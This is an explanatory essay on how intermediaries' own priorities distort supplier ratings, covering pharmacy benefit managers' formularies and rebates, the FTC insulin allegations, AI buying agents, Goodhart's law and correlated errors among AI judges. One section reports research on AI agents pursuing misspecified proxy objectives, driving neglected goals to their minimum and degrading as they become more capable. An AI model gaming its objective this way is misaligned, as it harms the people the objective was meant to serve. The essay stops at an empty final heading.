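# When intermediaries rate suppliers by their own priorities instead of the end user's

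## Who rates suppliers on someone else's behalf

Many buyers rely on someone else to compare suppliers. A broker picks which houses to visit, a procurement officer scores bids, an adviser recommends a fund, and an AI system may now search a whole market and return one name. Economists treat these arrangements as principal–agent problems, in which one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) but has interests of its own. When the agent rates suppliers, those interests can affect the ratings. A high rating may then reflect a payment from the supplier or a quick sale, leaving later readers with little information about what the buyer received.

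### A patient, an employer and a list of drugs

In United States drug insurance, each role falls to a different party. A woman who needs a daily medicine might have health cover through her job. Her employer sponsors the plan and probably funds it too. The *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that 71% of covered workers are in plans where the employer pays claims out of its own money. The employer hires a pharmacy benefit manager, either directly or through an insurer, to run the drug coverage. According to KFF's *What to Know About Pharmacy Benefit Managers (PBMs) and Federal Efforts* (2025), this intermediary between the plan and the drug makers negotiates prices, processes claims, draws up the list of covered drugs (the formulary) and sets what patients pay.

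Most formularies sort drugs into tiers, and a drug on a lower tier generally costs the patient less. In the sample plan on the US government's Medicare site (*How do drug plans work?*), tier 1 has most generics and the lowest copayment (a fixed charge per prescription), tier 2 has preferred brand-name drugs, tier 3 has non-preferred brands, and a specialty tier above these has very expensive drugs.

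Staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, examined internal documents from the six largest benefit managers to learn who decides where a drug is placed on a formulary. The FTC's *Pharmacy Benefit Managers* (2024) reports that a pharmacy and therapeutics committee makes clinical recommendations. A formulary committee, generally made up of the benefit manager's own employees from several departments, then decides the placement after reviewing the clinical advice and weighing business considerations. The staff's initial reading was that the formulary committee seeks to maximise profits for the benefit manager and its plan clients.

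So the benefit manager rates the drugs, though the plan has some say. The employer chooses the benefit manager, and the patient's doctor chooses the drug within the formulary's limits. The employer covers most of the claims, while workers contribute an average of $7,471 a year towards family premiums and then pay deductibles and a share of each bill. Drug makers also offer rebates in return for a favourable place on the formulary. Only the patient takes the medicine, and she bears the result if it suits her badly or costs more than she can afford.

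The patient is the *end user*, the person who finally receives the good or service and lives with the outcome. The benefit manager is an *intermediary*, a person, firm or AI agent that chooses or rates suppliers for someone else. The drug maker is the *supplier*. The tier is a *rating*, meaning any recorded judgment that orders suppliers, whether a number, a grade, a rank or a recommendation. (A tier grades a drug and not its maker, but the maker's sales depend on it.) The *proxy* is the quantity that stands in for the patient's interest, in this case whatever the committee actually rewards when it assigns tiers. A proxy can serve the patient well. If a committee rewards low cost and puts a cheap generic that works as well as the brand on tier 1, the plan and the patient both gain.

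### Ratings and choices

A formulary tier is a kind of rating because it ranks competing products to influence which ones people use, even though nobody presents tier 1 as the tier of the best drugs. *Pharmacy Benefit Managers and Medicaid* (2026), from MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, describes preferred drug lists as tools to encourage doctors and patients to use specific drugs, which typically face fewer hurdles such as prior authorisation. A patient who sees two similar medicines at $10 and $60 will reasonably take the $10 one, whatever the committee's reasons for ranking them that way.

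A shortlist works the same way with only two grades, in and out. A recommendation is cruder still, because it places one supplier first and leaves the others unranked. All of these leave out information that the rater had. A supplier that narrowly missed a shortlist of five looks the same as one that the rater dismissed at a glance, and neither supplier nor buyer can tell from the list why the rater chose as it did.

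Unlike a rating, a choice commits someone to a purchase, and it may leave no judgment for others to read. A person's choices and ratings can also differ. A purchasing manager might privately rank one caterer highest but hire another because the first had no free dates. She might also give a disappointing caterer four stars out of politeness and never book it again, in which case her choices would be a better guide to her opinion than her ratings. This matters for the evidence because researchers can often observe what intermediaries bought or recommended to a particular client, but much less often the ratings they would have recorded. An observed choice shows that one option came out ahead of the available alternatives on that occasion, but not by how much or how the other options ranked.

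With many choices one can do better. A common statistical model, the conditional logit, supposes that the chooser attaches a value *U* to each option and picks option *j* with probability

P(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*U*ₖ),

where the sum runs over everything on offer. If someone faces the same two products again and again and takes the first 73% of the time, the model implies a difference in value of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, fit a model of this kind to the purchases of AI shopping agents, varying prices, reviews and page positions at random so as to see which of them moved the choice. The result is something like a score, reconstructed from behaviour. It still falls short of a rating that the agent has written down for others, which it might compose by different standards.

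### What a rater may value instead

Three priorities often compete with the end user's outcome. The most obvious is payment from the supplier, which may be an open commission or a hidden kickback. The second is closing a deal quickly. An estate agent who earns a fee only when the sale completes gains little from advising a client to wait another month, even if waiting would bring a better price. The third is avoiding effort and conflict. An official who rates a contractor as poor may have to document the failings, attend a meeting and answer an appeal, while a "satisfactory" rating requires none of this. The official receives no payment for the easier rating and may think of himself as scrupulously honest.

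Raters can also make honest mistakes, such as misreading a specification, relying on stale data or judging from two deliveries where twenty were needed. These mistakes can harm the end user as much as a bribe, but they need different remedies. Averaging over many raters tends to cancel independent errors, and better information reduces them. Averaging does not remove a bias towards whoever pays if every rater receives the same kind of payment, and a better-informed rater may simply become more skilled at favouring the payer. Raters can share a mistake, so a consistent bias in the scores does not prove a motive, and a rater who dislikes effort will also check less and make more errors. To tell error from self-interest, one would need to know whether the bias follows the rater's own advantage and whether it would disappear if the rater had to live with the result.

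### AI systems as buyers

An AI buyer agent is a system that searches for, compares or purchases things for a person or firm. It usually consists of a language model, a set of instructions and some tools, such as a web browser or a connection to a shop's product data. In the test version that Allouah and colleagues built, the agent opens a shop page, takes an image of the eight products on display, reads their prices and reviews, explains its criteria and calls a function that puts one item in the cart. In their basic instruction, they state no requirements and tell the model to "use your best judgment about what would work well for a typical person". This leaves the model to decide what makes one product better than another, so whatever it favours becomes the proxy for the user's priorities.

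Firms already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers. In 2021 the shipping company Maersk began using agents from the start-up Pactum to negotiate freight contracts with its carriers. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, the system contacts carriers, bargains over several rounds about price, route obligations and payment terms, and closes individual deals without human involvement. SUEZ UK, part of a large environmental services group, also used Pactum's agents and reached 2,000 additional suppliers within two months. Many other companies use AI only for research and shortlists and leave the final decision to staff. In September 2025 OpenAI announced a similar service for consumers, Instant Checkout, which lets them buy products inside ChatGPT.

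O'Reilly's account presents these agents as more objective than human buyers because a salesperson's charm and a long friendship carry little weight with them. There is some truth to this, since an agent with fixed parameters has no career to protect and doesn't benefit from a supplier's hospitality. But according to the same account, such an agent evaluates what it can measure: price, contract terms, delivery specifications and compliance. That choice of measures can introduce another distortion, because a supplier whose strengths lie elsewhere, or whose terms are not in a form that software can read, may drop off the shortlist before any person looks at it.

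### The client and the end user

In Maersk's case, the measures are Maersk's own. The company is the agent's immediate client, so it gives the instructions and judges the work. Maersk in turn serves the businesses whose goods travel on those routes. A carrier might win the contract with a low rate and acceptable terms, then handle cargo carelessly in ways the terms do not cover. The agent would have done exactly what Maersk asked, but the loss would fall first on a business that had no part in the instructions.

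The employer occupies the same position in the drug chain. Suppose a medicine costs $300 a month and the employer has asked its benefit manager only to lower the plan's spending. The manager moves the drug to a higher tier, where the patient's share rises from 20% to 40%. The plan's monthly cost falls from $240 to $180, and the patient's rises from $60 to $120. The manager has served its client faithfully. If the patient now gives up the medicine, the plan saves another $180 a month and the manager's record looks even better. Brookings' *A brief look at current debates about pharmacy benefit managers* notes that cost sharing can lead patients to forgo high-value care.

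One can defend the employer on the grounds that lower plan spending may return to workers as lower premiums, a bargain that a healthy worker might have preferred in advance. Brookings makes the related point that employers and consumers can generally choose among plans with more and less generous cost sharing. But any saving on premiums is spread across everyone in the plan, while only those who need the drug pay the extra $60 a month. Whether the higher tier serves workers therefore depends on which workers are asked, and whether they are asked before or after they need the drug. Anyone measuring the end user's outcome has to settle both questions before concluding that a rating has gone wrong.

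Employers often cannot check even whether the benefit manager is serving *them*. The manager may earn money from drug makers and pharmacies as well as from the plan. The Department of Labor's *Proposed Pharmacy Benefit Manager Fee Disclosure Rule* (2026) points out that this makes the manager's pay hard for the plan's fiduciaries (the people legally responsible for running it) to evaluate. Marketplace's *New regulations will reveal drug middlemen fees and could lower costs* (2026) quotes a consultant to employers who likens their position to looking for a deal in the dark. That should change somewhat from 2027, when benefit managers must give employers that fund their own plans extensive data on fees and compensation, as Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *Labor Department finalizes sweeping PBM disclosure rule*. Under a separate law of February 2026, KFF notes, plan members will be able to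 request a summary. An employer that uses the new figures to press for lower plan spending could still approve the higher tier in the example above, since the savings would go to the employer.

### How far a rating travels

An intermediary's poor choice of supplier harms the buyer it was made for. An unreliable rating can also mislead people who never dealt with the intermediary and do not know what the intermediary was paid to do or trying to avoid. They take the score as a summary of experience with the supplier, and often consult it because they cannot judge the supplier themselves.

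The three biggest benefit managers processed nearly 80% of the roughly 6.6 billion prescriptions that US pharmacies dispensed in 2023, according to the FTC. Benefit managers keep several formularies for different clients, and some large insurers adapt their own, but a single placement can still determine the price of a drug for a great many patients. Business purchasing may be moving in a similar direction. O'Reilly cites an April 2026 survey by G2, a software review company, in which 51% of business software buyers began their research with an AI chatbot, up from 29% a year earlier. If many of those buyers ask the same few models the same question, the way one model ranks suppliers can shape many shortlists at once.

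Ratings can also influence the evidence used in later ratings. Brookings notes that a formulary largely determines how much patients use a drug, and a Senate committee report cited by the FTC lists "utilization trends" among the factors formulary committees consider. A drug that wins a preferred tier for reasons unrelated to patients may therefore show strong use at the next review, and the committee may count that use in its favour. Shared registries where AI agents leave feedback on suppliers could create a similar loop, in which one agent's score becomes part of the evidence the next agent uses to choose a supplier.

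## How a rater's priorities distort a supplier's score

A property manager keeps a list of repair firms and sends one of them when a tenant's boiler fails. The manager likes firms that finish quickly, because every open job brings more phone calls. The tenant wants a repair that lasts. If the manager scores the firms, the scores will reflect both speed and quality, so their usefulness to the tenant will depend partly on whether the fast firms also make repairs that last.

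### The score–outcome correlation

Let *x* be the list of a supplier's attributes, here speed and quality, each measured as a distance from the average supplier. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each attribute varies between suppliers and how the attributes vary together. The rater gives the attributes weights *w*ᵣ and scores the supplier *w*ᵣ′*x*, a weighted sum. The end user has weights of her own, *w*ᵤ, so the supplier is worth *w*ᵤ′*x* to her. Dividing the covariance of these two sums by the product of their standard deviations gives the score–outcome correlation:

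ρ = *w*ᵣ′Σ*w*ᵤ / √(*w*ᵣ′Σ*w*ᵣ · *w*ᵤ′Σ*w*ᵤ)

At ρ = 1, the rater ranks suppliers exactly as the user would. At ρ = 0, a high score does not predict what the user will get, and below 0, suppliers with high scores tend to be worse for her than those with low scores.

An attribute affects ρ only if it varies between suppliers. A $50 payment to the manager for each job would drop out of the formula if every repair firm made it, however much the manager valued it, but would stay in if some firms paid nothing.

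Suppose also that the attributes follow a joint normal distribution, the bell curve extended to several variables. A supplier whose score is *z* standard deviations above the mean is then worth, on average, ρσᵤ*z* more to the user than a typical supplier, where σᵤ is the standard deviation of her value across suppliers. The top score among *n* suppliers lies on average *m*ₙ standard deviations above the mean, where *m*ₙ is the expected maximum of *n* independent standard normal draws (0.56 for two suppliers, 1.16 for five, 1.87 for twenty). Picking the top scorer therefore gives the user an expected gain over a random pick of

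ρ · σᵤ · *m*ₙ.

Plant breeders use the same formula. In *A Genomic Selection Index Applied to Simulated and Real Data*, Ceron-Rojas, Crossa and colleagues (2015) calculate the progress from one round of selection by multiplying the intensity of selection, the standard deviation of the plants' true merit, and the correlation between that merit and the index that ranks the plants, then dividing by the length of the round. Breeders also face trade-offs between attributes. In the study's simulated maize, two of the four traits had a correlation of −0.5.

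Suppose the manager weights speed at 0.8 and quality at 0.6, while the tenant cares only about quality. If both attributes are scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of *c*, the formula reduces to ρ = (0.6 + 0.8*c*) / √(1 + 0.96*c*).

| Correlation between speed and quality | ρ | Tenant's gain from the top scorer of 20, in standard deviations of quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.54 |
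| 0 | 0.60 | 1.12 |
| −0.5 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| −0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.9 | −0.33 | −0.61 |

Suppose the average firm's repairs last 24 months, with a standard deviation of 6 months between firms. A manager who cared only about quality would choose, from twenty firms, one whose repairs last about 35 months. The manager in this example also values speed, and would choose a firm whose repairs last about 31 months on average if speed and quality were unrelated, or 27 if their correlation were −0.5. In the second case, the tenant would get slightly longer-lasting repairs if someone who cared only about quality chose between just two firms.

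When speed and quality have a correlation of −0.75, the manager's score is worthless to the end user, even though the manager sincerely gives quality a good deal of weight. That weight helps her, but the weight on speed cancels the benefit because fast firms tend to be careless. Below −0.75, she would do better with a firm chosen at random, and adding firms to the list makes her outcome worse because the manager can find an even faster one.

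### Very large payments

The gain formula assumes a normal distribution, under which extreme values are rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study what happens when that assumption is dropped. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.) They model the score as the true value plus an independent discrepancy and look only at the highest scores. If the discrepancy is normal, the correlation between score and value among these top scorers shrinks as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. If the true value has an upper limit and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution, stricter selection eventually stops helping. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the value's, the correlation among the top scorers turns negative, so stricter selection does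 harm.

Payments to raters could easily have a thick tail. If nineteen firms give the manager a calendar at Christmas and the twentieth gives him a holiday, the twentieth may top the list whatever the quality of its work. As a rough guide for such cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that even with an overall correlation as high as 0.9, a chooser should take no fewer than about the top half. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) cautions that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions, though they suggest that the relative thickness of the tails matters most.

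The discrepancy between a supplier's score and its true value may also depend on the true value, as it does when the best firms see no need to pay. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) allows for this dependence when both quantities are normally distributed, and shows that pushing up the score still raises the true value if the true value varies more than the discrepancy does.

### Adding more raters

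Averaging several managers' scores reduces their independent errors but not the bias from priorities they share. Suppose managers rate the same firms with the same weights, and each adds an independent error with a variance of 1. When speed and quality are unrelated, one manager's score has a correlation of 0.42 with quality. The average of ten managers' scores reaches 0.57, but adding more managers can't raise it above 0.60, the ρ of their shared priorities. When ρ is negative, averaging makes the score more misleading. At a speed–quality correlation of −0.9, one manager's score has a correlation of −0.11 with quality because random errors hide most of the bias. As more managers are added, the average's correlation with quality approaches −0.33.

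Averaging ratings helps when the raters have different biases. If half of the managers overvalue speed and the other half overvalue friendliness, and neither is related to quality, the errors partly cancel and ρ rises from 0.60 to 0.73. Averaging across several AI agents would not bring this benefit if they shared a habit, such as favouring the first offer they see.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how far this problem extends to language models that act as judges. Ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompt styles each, compared pairs of answers for which the researchers had trusted labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. The effective number of independent judges is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is that average correlation, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5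 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the effective number above about five. For three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the correlation was 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

These figures measure how much each extra judge adds, and a panel can be accurate even when extra judges add little. The three frontier models were right on 91–93% of the pairs, while the ten open-weight judges averaged 63%. Hossain and colleagues did not establish why the frontier models' errors coincide, so the figures do not prove that the models share priorities the way the property managers do.

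Using models from different companies may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. But Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between frontier models from different providers (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), panels that mixed model families under a shared prompt still made correlated errors.

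### When suppliers respond

Once repair firms learn what earns a high score from the manager, they have reason to change how they work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the standard account of how a reward for one task draws effort from another. One of their examples is a contractor who remodels a home. The owner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and is willing to divide it as the owner asks. Once the owner offers a bonus for finishing on time, only the hours spent on speed earn extra money. Since the hours are interchangeable in the model, the contractor spends all of them on speed.

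If the job is worthless without care, the owner's best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for speed. This holds even if the contractor does not mind risk, which rules out the usual explanation for fixed pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the result to explain why contracts often reward timely completion in commercial construction but seldom in home remodelling, even though it matters a great deal to the homeowner. Commercial work is more standardised, so buyers can specify and check its quality.

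Few real suppliers would abandon quality altogether for a small bonus. The economist George Baker proposed a more gradual measure of distortion, the cosine of the angle between the weights the performance measure rewards and the weights the buyer values. Budde (2006) shows in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* that, leaving risk aside, the square of this cosine is the share of the best possible surplus that the arrangement can achieve. Surplus here means the value of the supplier's effort minus its cost, and each task's cost rises with the square of the effort put into it. With the manager's weights of 0.8 and 0.6 and a tenant who wants only quality, the cosine is 0.6, so the arrangement can achieve 36% of the best possible surplus. If the attributes are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the cosine equals ρ.

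Speed and quality usually compete for the same working day, so doing more of one makes the other harder. Budde extends ρ² to cover this by replacing Σ with the inverse of the matrix describing the supplier's costs. If the costs interact with a strength of 0.5 (on a scale where 0 means independent tasks and 1 means perfect substitutes), the achievable share falls from 36% to 8%. At 0.75, the firm puts no extra effort into quality. The table has the same threshold, but it concerns differences between firms rather than one firm's use of its time. Both shares are upper limits because they assume that someone sets the strength of the reward for the good of everyone involved.

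Choosing the person in charge carefully can reduce the distortion. In *misaligned agents* (2026), incentives push a manager towards whatever the firm measures well, and the firm can offset this by appointing someone with an opposing bias.

### Incomplete goals in AI systems

AI researchers met the same problem in systems whose designers specified their goals incompletely. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so at some point the machine can gain more of one attribute only by giving up another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible level.

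One example is a content platform that cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four quantities cannot add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take more effort and money, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. If the platform starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, the total is 16. As the system shifts resources, the total can rise to 20, when all four stand at 5. It then falls to about 14 by the time diversity and well-being reach zero, while the designers' objective keeps rising.

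Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss has no limit if the neglected attribute can fall far enough and if, within the available resources, gains elsewhere cannot keep making up for its fall. This result applies better to suppliers that change year after year to suit the score. It does not apply directly to a property manager choosing among twenty existing firms, because the manager can do no worse than the worst of them.

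The manager's score also includes quality but gives it too little weight. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) uses the term "misweighting" for a proxy that includes the right factors but gives them the wrong relative weights. The study trained AI agents on nine flawed proxies, including one that misweighted commuting time and acceleration in traffic, and found that the agents' behaviour could worsen abruptly as they became more capable. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), even a slight reward for reaching a useful intermediate step can lead an agent to stay there and never go on to the goal.

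*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) summarises several later results. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that pursuing a proxy can reduce the true reward unless strong conditions hold. A year later, Gao and colleagues observed in practice that stronger optimisation first improved performance and then reduced it. In 2025, Khalaf and colleagues found related failures when a system generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, which is the same operation as hiring the top scorer of *n* suppliers.

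### Commissions and advice

When a seller pays the rater, the bias depends on what the sellers choose to offer. Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, model an adviser who recommends one of two products, A or B, to a customer who cannot judge them. The adviser believes that A is the more suitable with probability *q*. The sellers pay commissions of *f*ᴀ and *f*ʙ on a sale. The adviser also loses an amount *s* if the product turns out to be the wrong one, whether through a fine, a damaged reputation or a guilty conscience. It then pays to recommend A whenever

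*q* ≥ ½ − (*f*ᴀ − *f*ʙ) / 2*s*.

If a bad recommendation costs the adviser $400 and the commissions are $300 for A and $100 for B, the adviser recommends A whenever the probability that it suits the customer is above a threshold of 0.25. The adviser therefore recommends A even when B is almost three times as likely to suit the customer. If the gap between the commissions is $400, the adviser always recommends A. If both sellers pay $300, the threshold returns to one half and the advice is honest.

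Commissions distort advice only when they differ between sellers, just as payments affect ρ only when they vary between suppliers. Inderst and Ottaviani show that two sellers with equal costs will offer equal commissions. An adviser who cares little about suitability receives higher commissions from both sellers than one who cares more, but gives the same advice.

Commissions can even improve the outcome when one product costs less to provide. Suppose the right product is worth $1,000 more to the customer than the wrong one, and A costs $200 less to provide than B. An adviser without commissions who thinks A has a 45% chance of being right will recommend B. But choosing A saves $200 and reduces the customer's expected value by only $100, so A is the more efficient choice, as it is whenever its chance of being right is above 40%. Because the seller of A has a larger margin, it can pay a larger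 commission, which moves the advice towards A.

This gain may not reach the customer. Sellers in the model set prices equal to the customer's whole expected benefit, so the saving goes to the sellers and the adviser. Customers would share in it only if something outside the model held prices down, such as their ability to bargain or compare prices. Customers in the model also understand the adviser's incentives and adjust what they are willing to pay. A customer who took the advice at face value could pay too much for a product that does not suit her.

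Hidden commissions steer too many customers towards the cheaper product when the adviser has little to lose from bad advice, and too few when the adviser has a lot to lose. Disclosure makes customers less willing to pay for a product when its seller raises the commission, so both sellers cut their commissions, and the cheaper seller cuts more. Disclosure therefore improves the allocation when the adviser has little to lose and worsens it when the adviser has a lot to lose. In Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers*, Ottaviani says disclosure is good policy where a broker's future reputation doesn't matter, but argues that most brokers do care about theirs. Hidden commissions also give advisers more reason to become well informed, because customers pay more for better advice and sellers pass part of that money on to the adviser.

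An earlier model by Inderst and Ottaviani (2009) concerns a salesperson who works for a single seller and must both find customers and advise them. This is a multitask problem like the home contractor's, because a bonus for finding customers also rewards selling the product to people it does not suit.

In the 2011 model, every reason an adviser has to care about suitability depends on what later happens to the customer. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, argue that AI advisers differ, and model one as an agent whose payoff depends on the conversation and the facts but not on the user's eventual result. If its developers train it to seem helpful at the moment of advice, it may stress surprising features of a product over typical ones. In their numerical example, the adviser gives only accurate information and no seller has paid to distort its advice,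 yet a rational user gains nothing from it. They add that judging satisfaction after the user has acted could avoid this particular problem.

### When a self-interested rater's score is still useful

A positive ρ only means that choosing by the score beats choosing at random, and the end user may have a better alternative. Suppose the tenant could phone three repair firms herself and judge them with a correlation of 0.5 to their true quality. Picking the one she judged best would give her an expected gain of 0.42 standard deviations. If speed and quality have a correlation of −0.5, the manager's top scorer of twenty is still the better choice for her, at 0.52, because the manager compares more firms. At −0.6 the manager's choice is worth only 0.34, and she would do better to make the calls herself.

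How useful the manager's score is also depends on who uses it. A shop that loses business every hour it has no heating may care only about speed. At the same correlation of −0.5, the manager's score has a ρ of 0.69 for the shop and 0.28 for the tenant.

If the tenant knows the manager's weights and can see each firm's speed as well as its score, she can subtract the speed component and recover the quality exactly. If she knows the weights but sees only the score, she can trust it less but cannot correct it for any particular firm.

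A useful score can lose accuracy with repeated use. Ceron-Rojas and colleagues simulated seven rounds of maize breeding with two indexes. The correlation with true merit fell from 0.95 to 0.71 for the index that relied on genetic effects estimated at the start, but only from 0.91 to 0.83 for the one that used fresh measurements of the plants in each round. An unchecked supplier rating might well deteriorate faster, because suppliers, unlike plants, have good reason to study how they are scored.

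Ratings are hard to check because buyers usually see results only from the suppliers they hired. If a rating's correlation with the outcome (ρ) is 0.60 across the whole market, it is only about 0.29 among the top tenth of scorers. A researcher who compares scores with results only among hired suppliers could therefore dismiss a rating that had screened out bad suppliers reasonably well.

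## Pharmacy benefit managers and payments from drug makers

Drug makers routinely pay pharmacy benefit managers under written contracts, and most of these payments rise with the price of the drug. Many patients' pharmacy bills rise with that price too. A drug maker can therefore win a better place on the formulary by raising its price and paying more of it back to the manager, which leaves those patients worse off.

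### From list price to pharmacy counter

The maker of a branded drug sets a *list price* for wholesalers and other direct buyers (industry documents call it the wholesale acquisition cost, or WAC). The *net price* is what remains after the maker pays rebates and fees on the sale.

The FTC's September 2024 *Complaint* against the three largest benefit managers (Caremark, Express Scripts and OptumRx) explains how the bargaining works. The manager, or a purchasing group it owns, sends the makers of competing drugs a grid to fill in. Each maker enters the rebates it would offer if its drug were the only one of its type on the formulary, one of two, or one of many. Makers generally offer more for exclusivity. Since about 2012, a maker that offers too little has also risked having its drug excluded from the formulary, which usually means the plan pays nothing towards it.

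Drug makers pay these rebates as a percentage of the list price. They also pay fees for running the rebate programme and for access to sales data, and most of these fees are set the same way. A manager therefore collects more for the same paperwork when a drug's list price is higher.

The manager then draws up standard formularies, which many employers adopt unchanged because they lack the expertise to write their own. It often guarantees the employer a fixed rebate on every prescription. If a drug maker cuts its list price and its rebate together, the manager receives less but still owes the employer the same amount.

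How much a patient pays depends on her plan. If she has a fixed copayment of $25, the list price hardly affects what she pays. If she pays coinsurance (a percentage of the price) or has not yet met her deductible, the pharmacy normally calculates her share from the price before rebates. The rebate arrives later and goes to the manager and the plan. The FTC gives the example of a drug with a list price of $100 and a 75% rebate. A patient with 30% coinsurance pays $30, although the drug's price after the rebate is only $25, and the plan makes $5 on the prescription.

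The complaint cites 2023 KFF survey figures to show how many people this could affect. At least 23% of workers with employer drug coverage paid coinsurance on preferred brands, at an average rate of 26%, and 29% of adults with employer-based insurance had a high-deductible plan. Uninsured patients may pay the full list price.

### An invented example

Suppose two drugs work equally well and a manager must decide which to prefer. The figures are invented and exclude pharmacy and wholesaler margins. Drug A has a list price of $500, and its maker pays a $300 rebate. The manager keeps $30 of the rebate and passes $270 to the plan. Drug B has a list price of $180 and no rebate. The patient's coinsurance is 25%.

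| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient pays | $125 | $45 |
| Plan pays, after rebates | $105 | $135 |
| Plan and patient together | $230 | $180 |
| Manager keeps | $30 | $0 |
| Drug maker receives | $200 | $180 |

The manager earns $30 from A and the plan saves $30, so both prefer it. The patient pays $80 more for A than for B, which covers the plan's saving, the manager's $30 and an extra $20 for the drug maker. Together, the plan and the patient pay $50 more for A.

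The manager's preference fits the theory of commissions, since only one of the drug makers pays the manager. The plan's preference depends on the coinsurance rate. If the patient paid a fixed $40 for either drug, A would cost the plan $190 and B would cost it $140, so the plan would prefer B. At these prices, the plan prefers A when the coinsurance rate is above about 16%, and the average rate in the KFF figures is 26%.

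### How much the managers pass on

In May 2023 the three managers told Congress that they pass on about 95% to 98% of the rebates they receive for their clients. The FTC compares this with figures that managers reported to the Texas Department of Insurance. In 2022, fifteen managers collected $4.39 billion from drug makers on plans issued under Texas law and kept $409 million of it, or 9.32%. Drug Channels analyzed the same source and put the retained share between 7% and 21% for 2016 to 2021.

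These figures may be consistent, because the managers spoke of rebates, whereas the Texas total also includes fees and other payments. A manager could pass on nearly all the money classified as rebates in its contracts and still keep a good deal of money classified as something else. The FTC quotes a former Optum executive, who helped set up the company's purchasing group, as saying the intention was to create fees that it could keep. The purchasing groups do not disclose how much they keep.

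In the Texas data, only 0.0002% of the rebates went directly to the people who took the drugs, which would be less than $9,000 even as a share of the full $4.39 billion. This is largely the plans' decision. They can apply rebates at the pharmacy counter, which lowers the price used to calculate coinsurance, but few do, according to a 2023 industry report cited by the FTC.

### The insulin case

Doctors generally regard rapid-acting insulins from different makers as substitutes. In 2023, according to the FTC, Caremark's main formulary preferred Novo Nordisk's Novolog and excluded Eli Lilly's Humalog, while Express Scripts' main formulary did the reverse. A patient who changed jobs might have had to switch insulins for no medical reason. Opposite rankings of equivalent drugs are what one would expect if each manager had sold exclusivity to a different bidder, and patients can't use them to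 judge which drug is better.

The FTC alleges that the managers' demands for rebates drove up list prices. When it announced the case, the agency noted that Humalog's average list price rose from $21 in 1999 to more than $274 in 2017. Lilly's former head of diabetes said that the company raised prices to compensate for very high rebates. But drug makers have an interest in blaming the managers, and the timing only partly fits the allegation. In 2012, when the managers were only beginning to exclude drugs, Humalog already cost $122.60, nearly six times its 1999 price.

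The evidence about cheaper versions of the same insulin is stronger. In 2018 Lilly proposed to each of the three managers a lower list price for Humalog with the same net price. The FTC says none was interested. In May 2019 Lilly instead launched an unbranded version at half the list price, with a smaller rebate that left the net price about the same. Express Scripts and OptumRx kept the branded version as their only preferred rapid-acting insulin and excluded the unbranded one from their main formularies. Caremark did the same with a half-price Novolog in 2020, and OptumRx did so in 2022 with a version of Sanofi's long-acting insulin Lantus that listed for 60% less.

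Every patient who switched to the unbranded version would have brought in a smaller rebate, and the makers suspected that the managers excluded it to avoid this loss. Medical quality cannot explain these exclusions, because the products were clinically identical. Savings for the plan cannot explain them either, if the net prices matched as closely as the FTC alleges. Listing the unbranded version also would not have lowered the percentage rebate on the branded one, since the rate depended on how many makers were on the formulary, not on how many products each maker had there.

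The drug company Viatris had a similar experience when it launched Semglee, a long-acting insulin, in August 2020 at a list price 65% below that of Lantus. None of the three main formularies included it. The following year the Food and Drug Administration ruled that pharmacists could substitute Semglee for Lantus without a new prescription, and Viatris began to offer it in two versions, one with a low list price and one with a high list price and a large rebate. Express Scripts accepted the version with the high list price and excluded the other. An OptumRx employee joked that Viatris should charge "twice the price of Lantus with a huge rebate".

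Insulin users can suffer serious harm if they cannot afford their full dose. The FTC cites a study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in which 18.8% of insulin users with commercial insurance reported rationing the drug in 2021 because of its cost. This figure does not measure how much of the rationing the formularies caused, because some of these patients would have struggled to pay even for the unbranded versions.

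These are allegations, although many rest on the companies' own documents and employees' statements. All three managers have denied them, according to Olsen's *UnitedHealth, FTC reach proposed settlement in insulin case* (2026). In August 2025 they jointly asked for the case to end without a trial. Caremark, Express Scripts and OptumRx's *Respondents' Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) stresses the limits Congress placed on the agency's authority over unfair competition.

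### The case for the managers

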